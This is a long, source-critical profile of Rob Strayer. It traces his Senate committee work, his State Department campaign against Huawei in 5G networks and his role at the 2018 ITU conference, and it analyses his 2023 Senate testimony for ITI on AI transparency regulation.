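# Rob Strayer's career: Senate staff, State Department cyber diplomacy, the Information Technology Industry Council and after

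## Education and career, from his official biographies

Robert L. (Rob) Strayer is an American lawyer and former State Department official. He worked for two Senate committees, ran the department's cyber and communications policy during the first Trump administration, and then spent about four years as policy chief of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association that lobbies governments for technology companies. In that job, he presented the industry's position on AI transparency rules to the Senate in 2023. He is now president of the Critical Minerals Forum, a nonprofit association of miners, processors, investors and manufacturers that started with Pentagon research money.

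Most of the detail about Strayer's career comes from official biographies, which people, their employers or event hosts publish, usually without an independent check. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal group that has hosted Strayer, warns readers that in most cases the person supplies the text and the society does not edit it. At least a dozen hosts have posted a biography of Strayer, and many are copies of one another. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Rob Strayer* and the Vandenberg Coalition's *Robert Strayer* share a grammatical error ("He lead ITI's efforts"); the coalition is a foreign-policy group with Strayer on its advisory board. Agreement among the copies therefore adds little evidence. It is more useful to compare texts from different years with each other and with the few outside sources that mention the same positions.

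### From Denison to the Senate

The fullest biography dates from Strayer's time at the State Department, and a complete copy survives as the International Institute of Communications' *Robert L Strayer*. He took a BA in economics, summa cum laude, at Denison University and a law degree at Vanderbilt, where he belonged to the Order of the Coif, an honour society for top law graduates. Before going into private practice, he held the Si Karas fellowship in the Solicitor's Office of the Ohio Attorney General. He also clerked for Lanier Anderson, then chief judge of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, a job that involves researching cases and helping to draft opinions. The biographies don't date the degrees, the fellowship or the clerkship, and it is not clear whether the fellowship or the clerkship came first. He practised telecommunications law at the firm WilmerHale from 2002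 to 2005.

That year he moved to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee as a counsel, and he later became the Republicans' deputy staff director. According to the State Department text, he handled cybersecurity legislation and worked on the committee's investigation of the response to Hurricane Katrina. He left the committee in 2011.

*State Department’s Rob Strayer Begins Work Leading International Engagement*, an announcement by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, differs slightly from the official account. It dates his deputy staff directorship from 2006 to 2011 and gives its focus as counterterrorism. The dates are easy to reconcile because he could have joined as a counsel in 2005 and been promoted a year later, and CCIA could have left out the junior job. His focus is harder to determine. A homeland security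 committee deals with both terrorism and cybersecurity, and a biography introducing a cyber official had an obvious reason to put the cyber work first, but neither text shows how he divided his time.

From 2011 to 2012 he directed the homeland security project at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Tom Kean and Lee Hamilton, who had chaired the 9/11 Commission, led the project. Strayer set up a task force there that published a report on obstacles to sharing information about cyber threats.

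He then returned to the Senate as general counsel of the Foreign Relations Committee under Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican. A committee's general counsel is its chief lawyer, who oversees the drafting of its bills and advises the chairman on law and policy. CCIA lists his start date as 2012, while the State Department text doesn't include one. In 2015, while in that job, he taught a seminar on cybersecurity law as an adjunct at George Mason University.

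### The State Department and ITI

In September 2017 Strayer became deputy assistant secretary of state for cyber and international communications and information policy. He ran that policy area within the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs, ranking below an assistant secretary. He led negotiations with foreign governments on cybersecurity, the internet, data and privacy, including the American campaign over 5G equipment suppliers.

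He left the State Department for ITI in 2020. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that he would lead ITI's global policy division, and Inside Cybersecurity's *State Dept. cyber leader Strayer decamps for senior post* described him as the department's top cybersecurity official. Its follow-up, *Strayer’s departure highlights progress, unresolved questions in State Dept.’s cyber program*, described him as "earning high marks" but said his exit reopened old questions about how the department organised its cyber work.

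ITI is a lobby founded in 1916, and its members include Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel, according to Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). *John Miller*, a profile of ITI's general counsel on the OECD's AI site, puts the membership at 80 companies. The policy chief of such an association develops positions its members can share and directs the staff who argue for them before governments. As executive vice president of policy, Strayer covered privacy, cybersecurity, trade, technical standards, artificial intelligence and taxation in every region where ITI worked.

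The U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography dates Strayer's job at ITI from 2020 to 2024. In June 2024 ITI appointed Sean Murphy to succeed him. Murphy had been a consultant to the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative and before that a lawyer at Dolby and Qualcomm. Axios' *Tech Policy* (2024) and the American National Standards Institute's column *Movers and Shakers* (2024) both reported the appointment on 7 June. Murphy took the same title and took over the global policy division, which has teams in Europe, Asia and the Americas.

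The month Strayer left is less certain. *Rob Strayer*, a page from the energy conference CERAWeek, lists him as president of the Critical Minerals Forum and gives him a session on 18 March 2024. He may therefore have changed jobs more than two months before ITI named Murphy, but the page also carries the dates of the 2025 conference, so the organisers may have updated his biography after the session.

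### Old listings and missing years

Several organizations have outdated biographies of Strayer on their websites. The Federalist Society's page and *Robert Strayer*, from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), still place him at ITI. Concordia, which convenes policy summits, still lists his earlier job at the State Department in its *Robert Strayer*. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, where he is "Commissioner for Lawfare" on a commission that advises governments on emerging technology, has two conflicting pages. Its *Rob Strayer* lists the Critical Minerals Forum as his employer, while the other page still lists ITI. Murphy's appointment settles which employer is current.

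Stanford Mineral-X's *Agenda*, the programme of a university conference on minerals, lists him as president of the Forum for a panel on 17 June 2026 about AI and digitisation in Africa. No later change of post seems to have been reported by early December. Some hosts call him president and others call him president and chief executive, with no sign that these are different jobs.

The World Economic Forum's *Rob Strayer*, Aspen Digital's *Rob Strayer* and the Abu Dhabi Maritime Academy's *Rob Strayer*, all newer biographies, leave out ITI. All three refer to the "first Trump Administration", so they were almost certainly written after Trump's re-election in November 2024. A fourth, from CERAWeek, includes the job but identifies ITI only as "the leading technology trade association".

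ITI may have been left out for innocent reasons. Short biographies leave out old jobs, and these also omit the Homeland Security Committee and the Bipartisan Policy Center, which were already missing from the ITI-era text. A host in the minerals business might also care little about a technology lobby. Still, ITI was his most recent employer before the Forum, and he worked there longer than at the State Department. Someone who read only the World Economic Forum's page would not learn that he had represented large technology companies on AI or any other issue.

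### "Ambassador"

The biographies differ most over his rank at the State Department. The table runs roughly from older wording to newer.

| Host | Title in the State Department years | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia | Deputy assistant secretary; the president's choice to lead a 2018 delegation | Predates the job |
| International Institute of Communications | The same, but chosen "as an Ambassador" to lead the delegation | Predates the job |
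| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Deputy assistant secretary; "an ambassador" to lead the delegation | Named, 2020–2024 |
| Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy | Deputy assistant secretary; "U.S. ambassador for" the 2018 conference | Named |
| CERAWeek | Deputy assistant secretary "for technology diplomacy" | Described, not named |
| Aspen Digital | "Ambassador for technology diplomacy"; the delegation is a separate item | Absent |
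| World Economic Forum | "Ambassador for technology diplomacy"; no delegation | Absent |

The delegation attended the 2018 Plenipotentiary Conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, in Dubai from 29 October to 16 November. The conference is the ITU's top decision-making meeting and is held every four years. The earlier biographies use "ambassador" only for his role on that trip, but the newest uses it as the title for his whole job.

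The earlier version fits the other evidence much better. When Strayer started in 2017, CCIA's president, Ed Black, said he hoped the new deputy assistant secretary would receive an ambassadorship, which makes sense only if the post did not come with one. In April 2018, six months before Dubai, U.S. Mission Geneva (2018) reported on a reception Strayer helped host for ITU delegates and gave his title only as deputy assistant secretary.

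American law also has a procedure for this kind of trip. Under the U.S. Code's *Appointments by the President*, an ambassador normally needs the Senate's consent, but the president may confer the "personal rank" of ambassador without a Senate vote on someone carrying out a special mission of no more than six months. The rank brings no extra pay. The president must first send the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a written report explaining why the rank is necessary, what dates it will cover, why the president is not seeking a vote, and any possible conflict of interest. The report must arrive at least 30 days before the rank is conferred, unless the president certifies in it that the matter is too urgent to wait. A report on Strayer would have gone to the committee where he had been general counsel until the year before.

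The evidence strongly suggests that he received his title this way. The conference lasted less than three weeks, well within the limit, and none of the biographies mentions a Senate confirmation. But neither a public notice of the conferral nor the report to the committee has been found, so the exact dates of his rank are unknown.

Strayer was still being called ambassador in 2020, when any six-month rank from the Dubai conference would have expired. The CYBERSEC Forum billed him as "Ambassador Robert L. Strayer" and MeriTalk wrote "Amb.", a courtesy Washington commonly extends to people who once held the rank. "Ambassador for technology diplomacy" goes beyond that courtesy because it sounds like the name of a standing office. Strayer was a deputy assistant secretary, and the phrase appears neither in the biographies from his time in that post nor in the press reports of his departure. It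 combines a temporary rank with a loose description of his regular work and should not be read as a formal title.

### Posts and results

The biographies are decent evidence for degrees, employers and most dates. Such facts are easy to check and awkward to get wrong, and outside sources that cover them mostly agree. But an accurate statement can still make Strayer's role sound bigger than it was. The State Department biography lists him as "vice-chair of the conference" in Dubai. ITU minutes confirm this, but show that he was one of six vice-chairs, elected by acclamation with delegates from Saudi Arabia, Romania, Russia, Iran and Kenya.

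The biographies' claims about results are weaker. Most versions mention "dozens" of dialogues with foreign governments, but this is a count of meetings and doesn't show whether any government changed its policy. The boldest claim is that he "managed the successful election" of the first American in more than two decades to a senior management post at the ITU. The ITU's *Minutes of the Seventh Plenary Meeting* (2018) show that Doreen Bogdan-Martin was elected director of the agency's development bureau on the first ballot. She won 95 votes, with 89 needed, and her two rivals won 66 and 16. In the account of the vote, an unnamed American delegate thanks the countries that supported her, but Strayer's name does not appear. Minutes of this kind would not normally cover campaigning, so the omission is not evidence against his claim, but the claim still rests on his own biography.

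## What the public record shows of his Senate and State Department work

Strayer's share of the work on his two Senate committees is hard to identify because aides draft bills, but senators introduce them and take the credit or blame. The public record shows more of his State Department work because he testified under his own name, although he was speaking for the administration.

Strayer, a former telecommunications lawyer, reviewed the communications failures that followed Hurricane Katrina, according to his biography from the International Institute of Communications. The biography doesn't name the cybersecurity legislation he handled.

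### The 2010 cybersecurity bill

The most likely candidate is the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. Joseph Lieberman, the independent who chaired the Homeland Security Committee, introduced it in June 2010 with Susan Collins, the committee's senior Republican, and the Democrat Tom Carper. The committee's hearing record, *Cyber Security--2010* (2011), lists Strayer on the Republican staff as "Minority Director of Homeland Security Affairs". His biographies instead call him deputy staff director, so he may have held the two titles at different times, or the biographies may have simplified.

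Lieberman told the hearing that the government's efforts to protect computer networks were "disjointed, understaffed, and underfinanced". The bill would have created a White House office to lead those efforts under a Senate-confirmed director. Lieberman wanted the Senate to confirm the director partly because the White House had refused to let its existing cyber coordinator testify. A new centre in the Department of Homeland Security would have protected civilian government networks and overseen the defences of the most important private ones.

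The department would have enforced "risk-based performance requirements" for power grids, banks and telephone networks whose failure could cause a regional or national catastrophe. Companies could have chosen how to meet the requirements, and those that complied would have received some protection from lawsuits. Strayer later used the term "risk-based" often, first about 5G and then about AI.

The most disputed clause would have let the president impose emergency measures on a select group of critical companies if a cyberattack threatened disaster. The measures would have lasted 30 days, with the option of extending them. Lieberman acknowledged "some concern and controversy" about the clause. Collins answered that the bill gave the government no new surveillance powers and would not let it "take over" private networks.

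The committee approved the bill unanimously, according to its notice *Committee Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Legislation*. ProPublica's *S.3480* dates the last major action to 15 December 2010 and lists no vote by the full Senate. The bill expired with that Congress a few weeks later. Strayer left the committee in 2011. Senators tried again with a broader Cybersecurity Act, which they revised and reintroduced in July 2012 (*The Revised Cybersecurity Act of 2012*). That bill also failed, and attention moved to a possible executive order, according to *The Rockefeller Letter and the Cybersecurity Debate* by the law firm Cadwalader.

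Strayer very probably worked on the 2010 bill, since he was a senior Republican homeland security aide when Collins co-sponsored it. How much of it he wrote is unknown. In their opening remarks, Carper thanked his aide Erik Hopkins by name, but Lieberman and Collins named no staff.

### The task force on sharing threat information

His own views are easier to find after he moved to the Bipartisan Policy Center. In *Statement by Rob Strayer on the Cyber Proposal*, Strayer (2011) called the cybersecurity proposal that the Obama White House published in May 2011 "a significant step forward", but said it did not define clearly enough what the government could do, together with private companies, during a major attack. He cited Cyber ShockWave, a simulated attack that the center had staged the year before with former senior officials playing the Cabinet. The players were unsure who was responsible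 for what, and the private sector owned most of the infrastructure at risk. The emergency clause in the 2010 bill had addressed the same problem.

The task force Strayer had set up at the center published its report on 19 July 2012, the day senators introduced the revised Cybersecurity Act. According to ClearanceJobs, the group's chairs were Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, and the businessman Mortimer Zuckerman.

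The center's summary, *Cybersecurity Task Force*, describes a collective action problem. A company under attack learns things that would help others defend themselves, such as the internet addresses the attackers are using or the signature of their malware. Sharing this information may break a privacy law or invite a lawsuit, so companies keep it to themselves, and all of them are less safe. The task force thought some of the legal obstacles were real and others only "perceived", but even a perceived risk can stop a company from sharing.

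Most of the remedies were changes to the law, which CNET's *Legal, regulatory risks keep firms from sharing cyber threat data* listed in detail. The task force wanted Congress to shield the clearinghouses that collect and distribute threat data from liability. It also wanted communications companies to have clear authority to monitor malicious traffic, with a customer's consent, and share what they found with the government. Agencies, in turn, would have to release technical threat data in unclassified form. Nextgov/FCW's *Critical Read* (2012) highlighted a related proposal for faster security clearances, since electricity companies often had few or no employees cleared to read classified warnings. The proposals also included the emergency power, which would let the president certify an emergency to Congress and then require companies to take "reasonable countermeasures".

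Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told CNET that the report would roll back privacy law and give immunity to companies that helped the government. He had a particularly good point about data breaches. The task force proposed requiring companies to notify customers only when there was a credible risk of harm, and shielding those that complied from state breach laws and from federal action over unfair trade practices. Companies can share a malicious address with each other and still tell customers about a breach. The task force argued that lower legal risk would encourage companies to report incidents, but the exemption would also have helped companies with poor security.

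Congress passed a narrower measure in 2015, when Strayer was already at the Foreign Relations Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) describes a voluntary system in which companies can share threat information with the government and each other. The law protects companies from liability for sharing, much as the task force had wanted. But many others had asked for the same protection, and there is no evidence that the law came from the task force's report.

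The law now remains in force through short extensions, the latest of which runs to 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Rand Paul, who chairs Strayer's old committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

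The public record of his years with Bob Corker is thinner. In October 2017 The Chattanoogan quoted Corker's chief of staff thanking Strayer for five years of service, which supports a start date of 2012. The same article named David Kinzler as Corker's new legislative director and described him as Strayer's replacement. Strayer therefore seems to have been the senator's main adviser on legislation as well as the committee's general counsel. His biographies don't mention the advisory role.

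### The case against Huawei

At the State Department, Strayer worked on the American campaign to keep Chinese equipment, above all Huawei's, out of other countries' 5G networks. In October 2019 he told senators under oath that he had made "many dozens of trips" for the campaign. The hearing record, *Supply Chain Security, Global Competitiveness, and 5G* (2020), includes his account of visiting three Gulf countries over one Labor Day weekend with the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American networks.

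He submitted *Prepared Statement of Robert L Strayer* (2019) to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 14 May and *Prepared Statement of Robert L. Strayer* (2019) to the Senate Homeland Security Committee on 31 October. The October statement gives the full argument.

Strayer expected electricity distribution, remote medicine and driverless vehicles to depend on 5G networks, which would make a breakdown far more dangerous than one on older networks. A company that builds and services a network has access to it and knows its weak points, so a hostile government with power over that company could cut off services, intercept messages or steal trade secrets.

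His test for suppliers was therefore mainly about law and government. He said countries should ask whether a supplier's home government could force it to work with the intelligence services, and whether there were meaningful checks on that power. He said the test should apply to suppliers from every country but that his main concern was China. He argued that China's National Intelligence Law requires companies and citizens to help the security services and keep that help secret, and that no independent court could protect a company that refused.

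The test is weak because it measures what China could order rather than what Huawei had done. Strayer's October statement contains no example of China spying through Huawei equipment. His main example of theft was a hacking campaign by people associated with China's Ministry of State Security, who broke into companies that manage computer systems for others and reached clients in at least 12 countries. He did not connect the campaign to Huawei, and it arguably shows that China could steal on a large scale without building the network. He also accused Chinese firms of helping authoritarian governments with surveillance and censorship, but in those cases the customers wanted the surveillance. The argument is stronger on sabotage, because past good behaviour would not reassure a government much if a rival could switch off its power grid during a crisis.

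Some governments hoped to limit the danger by keeping Chinese suppliers out of the core of the network, which routes traffic and identifies users, while letting them provide equipment for the edge, such as the radio gear on masts. Strayer argued that this would fail because 5G moves computing towards the edge. Equipment that mattered little in a 4G network would do sensitive work, and an attacker could exploit an untrusted supplier "anywhere in the network".

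Strayer was also concerned about Huawei's low prices. In written answers after the May hearing, *Questions for the Record* (2019), he attributed them to Chinese state support, including cheap or interest-free loans from state-owned banks, and warned that competitors might leave the market. These answers also show that officials may write little of their own testimony. Another State Department official drafted the answer on prices, and fifteen colleagues cleared it.

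### What the allies did

Strayer presented the Prague Proposals, a set of recommendations for secure 5G networks, as a sign of progress. They came out of a May 2019 meeting that the Czech government hosted for representatives of 32 countries, the European Union and NATO. By his account, the proposals called for fair competition, transparency and the rule of law. The United States then encouraged other governments to endorse them and signed joint declarations or memorandums on 5G with countries including Romania and Poland.

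The second document was the EU's risk assessment of October 2019. Strayer welcomed its warning about suppliers that a foreign government could pressure, especially one without democratic checks. The assessment also supported the view that the line between core and edge would blur. But by his account, it concluded that every part of the network needed stronger security. That is compatible with buying from Huawei under strict controls, which Strayer thought could not work.

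Neither document banned anyone. In *Why the Trump administration is so concerned about Huawei*, a PBS interview from the day of the May hearing, Nawaz pointed out to Strayer that no European country had joined the American ban and that British intelligence thought it could manage the risk. Strayer replied that the campaign's first aim was to make governments acknowledge the danger, and that every country and telephone company now did. That aim was much easier to achieve than a ban. He also said that Australia and Japan had already banned Huawei, but his October statement was more careful about Japan, which had told operators to take "appropriate" measures against supply chain risks.

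Huawei replied that it was an independent company with no obligation to work with the Chinese government, and its chairman offered to sign agreements not to spy. Strayer called the argument "completely feckless" because the Communist Party could order the company to break such a promise the next day. If he was right about Chinese law, the offer gave little protection against spying. Chinese government spokesman Geng Shuang objected that bringing politics into 5G would hurt its development and the common interests of other countries.

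Many governments had the more practical objection that Huawei's equipment was good and cheap. Strayer answered that Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung made equally good equipment. He also told senators in May that Washington was not asking companies with Huawei equipment "to rip it out of the ground today", Government Technology reported.

The United States had not solved the problem at home either. At the October hearing, FCC commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel said that nobody had a complete map of the Huawei equipment in American networks and that removing it would cost between $700 million and $1 billion. She also argued that excluding suppliers would offer only limited protection, because American networks would still connect to foreign ones. She proposed research into networks that could withstand insecure equipment elsewhere. Strayer agreed that a disruption abroad would quickly reach the United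 States, but he used the point to support his campaign to get other countries to change suppliers.

In January 2020 Britain barred Huawei from the core of its 5G networks and capped the company's share of the rest at 35%, a policy Strayer had argued against. That July, after new American export controls threatened Huawei's supply of chips, Britain ordered operators to remove all the company's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The timing suggests that the export controls mattered more than Strayer's argument about Chinese law. The EU's 2020 list of recommended measures left the choice to its member states, and many kept Huawei. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would require the removal of high-risk suppliers from mobile networks.

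### The 2018 ITU conference

Strayer led a delegation of more than 90 people to the ITU conference in Dubai. The clearest American success there was Doreen Bogdan-Martin's election. His State Department biography also claims "successful, pro-innovation results" for the United States on resolutions about cybersecurity and emerging technologies, but does not name them.

Delegates adopted no resolution on AI. They dropped a proposed text in a dispute over whether it should exclude AI governance from the ITU's remit. The wording mattered because resolutions guide the agency's work between conferences. Without an exclusion, governments that wanted the ITU to help set rules for AI could have cited the text in support.

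Having no text was a tolerable result for a government that wanted to keep the ITU out of AI governance. The biography may include it among the successes, though it doesn't mention AI and credits the results on resolutions to the United States. No evidence has emerged of what Strayer himself did in the AI negotiations. The next conference, in Bucharest in 2022, adopted a resolution that limited the ITU's AI work to telecommunications and the agency's existing mandate.

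## What he argued for the technology industry in Congress

Strayer set out ITI's position on artificial intelligence most fully on 12 September 2023, before the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on consumer protection. The hearing covered transparency, or what companies should have to tell people about the AI systems they build and use. He testified as ITI's policy chief on behalf of its members, which included both developers and users of AI, so his testimony is much better evidence of what those companies could agree on than of his private opinions.

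In *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer*, Strayer (2023) put the worldwide economic benefit of AI at $14 trillion to $25 trillion. He warned that broad and prescriptive regulation could hand America's lead to competitors, "including authoritarian nations". He was now using foreign competition to argue for regulatory restraint, whereas in his 2019 testimony on 5G he had used competition with China to argue that governments should restrict companies. Some of his evidence predated ChatGPT by three years, including a 2019 survey in which 73% of executives said they might go out of business if they could not expand their use of AI.

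He also argued that developers could move abroad to escape "stifling regulations", because open-source models and falling training costs made it easier to work anywhere. This warning is reasonable for limits on research but applies less well to consumer transparency rules, because a country can require disclosure from anyone who sells to its residents, wherever the engineers work.

### When Congress should legislate

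Strayer wanted Congress to start with how AI is used in each case. A program that suggests the next word in an email and one that screens job applicants may use similar technology, but a mistake by the screening program can keep someone from getting a job. He argued that some uses of AI do not harm people at all, so there is no reason to regulate them.

Strayer argued that Congress should then check which laws already cover the harm. He listed the Civil Rights Act for discrimination, the Federal Trade Commission Act for deceptive practices, product liability law for physical injuries and copyright law for disputes over training data. He wanted new legislation only for specific harms that existing law did not cover or covered inadequately.

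He acknowledged that the lack of a comprehensive federal privacy law was a large gap. ITI wanted Congress to pass one that would override state laws. But in 2022 it had objected to the compulsory evaluations and impact assessments for algorithms in a leading privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. ITI thought these requirements were premature and would cover far more than AI.

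People can't rely on existing law without evidence. A rejected job applicant can hardly bring a discrimination claim over a model she doesn't know about. Transparency rules can therefore be useful even when the law already prohibits the harm, and Strayer partly recognised this in his own disclosure proposals.

For practical details, he looked to the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, published in January 2023. This voluntary guidance sets out four tasks, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. A company following it assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out where they could arise, tests for them and decides what to do about them. ITI and its members had helped develop the framework. Strayer asked policymakers to examine how companies were adopting it, and ITI had encouraged the government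 to explore using it in federal contracts.

He also wanted Congress to consider international standards before imposing new requirements. The main international standards bodies were then writing a standard for how organisations manage AI, including bias, safety and privacy. Strayer argued that regulation could not work well without specific standards for measuring and evaluating models. He had a point, since a law against "unsafe" AI means little if nobody agrees how to test for it. However, he also told senators that American and other Western companies were leading the work on standards, so Congress would have been waiting partly for companies it was considering regulating.

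### His terms for transparency rules

Strayer described transparency as being clear about how an AI system "is built, operates, and functions". He wanted transparency requirements to increase with the risk, so that companies would not have to produce detailed disclosures for harmless products. He also wanted the requirements to suit the audience, because a regulator or an engineer can use technical information that would only confuse a customer.

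Strayer argued that companies should disclose AI that interacts directly with users or plays a significant role in decisions. He said the disclosure should explain in plain language roughly how the system works, what it can do and where it is known to perform poorly.

Strayer argued that the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, should be responsible for making the disclosure to consumers. He said the developer, which builds the system, should not write sales terms that prevent the deployer from doing so. He supported sharing information between the two but did not specify the minimum a developer must share.

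He opposed any requirement to reveal source code or sensitive intellectual property, saying this could expose trade secrets and help malicious actors manipulate a system. Source code is probably the less important of the two, because a modern AI model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data and what it learned from them, and outsiders can test its results without reading the code. "Sensitive IP" is a much wider category, which companies could also use to withhold details of the training data.

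Under Strayer's scheme, for example, a bank that bought a model from a software company to assess loan applications would tell applicants that AI plays a significant part in the decision and give them a short explanation of the model and its known limitations. The software company would owe applicants nothing directly. If the software company had never tested the model on self-employed people, the bank might not know about that weakness and so could not disclose it.

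Under Strayer's scheme, a rejected applicant would not learn what data the developer had used or how often the model wrongly rejected people like her. American credit law already requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, which supports Strayer's point about existing laws. But the reasons for one decision do not show whether the model treats a group unfairly. A regulator could use its existing powers to examine the bank's lending, but the scheme would not guarantee the regulator an independent test of the model or access to the source code.

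### Calls for stronger rules

Victoria Espinel, another industry lobbyist, disagreed with Strayer on whether to legislate. She ran BSA | The Software Alliance, whose members sell software to businesses and include Microsoft, also an ITI member. She told Congress "Do not wait", according to the official record of the hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She praised the NIST framework but thought voluntary adoption was insufficient. Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* reported that she called mandatory measures such as impact assessments "essential".

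Espinel wanted companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI to run risk management programmes, carry out annual impact assessments and certify publicly that they had done so. High-risk uses would include decisions about jobs, housing, credit and health care. An assessment would identify what could go wrong, estimate how serious it might be and record what the company had done about it.

She and Strayer both distinguished developers from deployers, but she proposed legal duties for both. In her example of a bank, the developer knows what data went into the model, while the bank can see whether its loan decisions put part of the community at a disadvantage. Her proposal would have required both to look for problems, but the loan applicant would not necessarily have learned much more, because companies would conduct the assessments internally.

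Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University went further, criticising leading AI companies for refusing to disclose the sources of their training data and how they trained their models. He wanted Congress to require standard documentation of the data, similar to a nutrition label, that an independent auditor could verify. For high-stakes uses such as health care and recruitment, an auditor would also have to evaluate the system before anyone deployed it.

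Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, questioned the risk-based approach itself. He argued that it leaves much of the responsibility to private companies and may create gaps in protection for already vulnerable people. He wanted legislation to start from people's rights, with independent audits and duties for everyone from the developer of the underlying model to the platform that distributes its output.

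The senators were divided too. Amy Klobuchar was working with the Republican John Thune on a bill to make companies identify and reduce AI risks. Todd Young took a position close to Strayer's and said existing law would address the "vast majority" of concerns. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, feared that mandatory impact assessments would come to resemble American environmental reviews, which he said on average ran to more than 600 pages and took four and a half years. Espinel answered that Congress could limit the assessments to a few essential questions.

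Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, argued against compulsory audits in a letter to the subcommittee. He wrote that financial accounts either add up or they don't, but there is no scientifically correct amount of privacy or safety for an algorithm. He also warned that audits could be out of date before they were finished, since companies update some systems every week. These are real problems, but audits can still be useful. An auditor can measure how often a loan model makes mistakes for different groups, even if lawmakers must decide how large a difference is acceptable. Krishnan's proposal for NIST to write standards for particular high-stakes uses would have helped with this.

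### Strayer's replies

During the hearing, Strayer never responded to Krishnan's proposal for independent audits, and no senator asked him about it. After Espinel defended compulsory impact assessments, Young asked whether anyone else wanted to comment, and no one, including Strayer, did.

On openness, Strayer mainly argued that companies were already publishing model cards, which are fact sheets describing a model's features, limits, intended uses and data sources. IAPP's *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation* also reported this argument. Strayer called the explanations "pretty fulsome", but Krishnan later said in written answers that model cards described training data only in general terms and lacked a sufficiently detailed standard template. Without a common template, it is hard to compare models or notice what a developer has left out.

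John Hickenlooper, who chaired the hearing, asked how an enforcement system could hold malicious users of AI accountable. Strayer pointed to law enforcement and existing laws, and did not propose a new enforcement system. He added that good risk management makes models harder to manipulate, and suggested lighter requirements for small businesses and for experiments not intended for commercial release.

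The hearing also covered deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Krishnan wanted Congress to require watermarks on AI-generated content and tools to detect them. Strayer supported an open technical standard for showing where content came from, public education and a role for NIST. For international work, he suggested a group of companies and other interested parties, like the one technology platforms had formed to remove terrorist material.

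After the hearing, Hickenlooper asked Strayer in writing whether companies should tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In his written answer, which the Senate Commerce Committee published with the transcript, Strayer said yes, but referred only to systems that could "materially deceive or influence a user's decision-making". His original testimony had called for disclosure whenever AI interacted directly with users. The narrower wording would leave companies more room to decide that a chatbot did not need a notice.

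Hickenlooper also asked what happens when members of a company's internal AI review board disagree with its engineers. Strayer replied that the boards varied and aimed to bring together different perspectives. He did not explain how companies settled disputes, so it remained unclear whether a board could stop a product.

He was more specific about developers when he answered Cruz. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, and both main drafts would have placed duties on the developers of foundation models, which other companies can adapt for many purposes. Strayer wanted those duties to apply only when someone used a model for a high-risk purpose. He also warned that giving regulators access to source code could "significantly impede innovation".

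His approach would spare developers strict requirements for products that mostly do harmless work. But a developer chooses the training data before it knows every use of the model, and a bank that later buys the model may be unable to correct those choices. Some duties therefore have to apply early to prevent the problem.

Cruz asked Strayer how small businesses were reacting to proposals for AI regulation, and Peter Welch asked him whether AI would strengthen the largest technology companies. Strayer gave both senators almost the same paragraph, saying that ITI "primarily represents large technology sector companies" but that its members welcomed competition and relied on small firms as partners and customers. He also told Cruz that badly designed regulation would hurt small businesses in particular, but he gave no examples of what those businesses had told ITI.

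### The 2022 testimonies

Strayer had already testified for ITI twice in 2022. On 22 June he spoke to the House Homeland Security Committee about the security benefits and risks of emerging technologies. He cited that testimony in 2023 when he argued that defenders need AI to keep up with increasingly automated cyberattacks. Traditional security software looks for known malware signatures, so it can miss a new attack, but AI can look for suspicious behaviour. He also made one of his exceptions to detailed disclosure for security reasons, since an exact description of how a company detects fraud or spam could help people avoid detection.

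On 29 September he testified to the Senate Banking Committee about outbound investment, American money that goes into foreign companies. The concern was that some of it could help China develop military technology. He returned to the subject at the 2023 AI hearing, a month after President Biden ordered restrictions on such investment. Jerry Moran asked him whether restrictions on China could work, since Huawei had just released a phone with an advanced chip that was apparently made in China. Without addressing the phone, Strayer called the existing export controls on chips "quite robust" and supported starting with narrow investment rules. He wanted the government to focus on military uses, protect the revenue that American companies spend on research and persuade allies to adopt similar rules.

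### ITI's position in 2026

Two years after Strayer's successor took over, ITI was still warning Congress about broad AI rules. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June that regulating one part of the industry would affect the others. For example, a rule on AI models could change how cloud companies allocate computing power and plan data centres, which would affect the market for chips. He asked Congress to give more money and a permanent basis in law to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models and develops security standards. The request fits Strayer's earlier preference for technical standards.

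ITI's requests on trade had become much more detailed. Flynn wanted Congress to leave the technical limits in export controls to the Commerce Department, and he criticised a bill that would make companies track exported AI chips. Like Strayer, he argued that controls work better when allies adopt them too. He also praised Congress for passing a law on outbound investment. Much of the rest of his testimony concerned chip factories, electricity and critical minerals, and he made no proposal about telling consumers when companies use AI. The hearing was about the economy, so the omission doesn't mean that ITI had abandoned its earlier position on disclosure.

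Governments have since passed some of the transparency laws that the witnesses debated in 2023. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, with rules on telling people when they are interacting with AI and on labelling deepfakes. California passed a law the same year requiring developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, and another in 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

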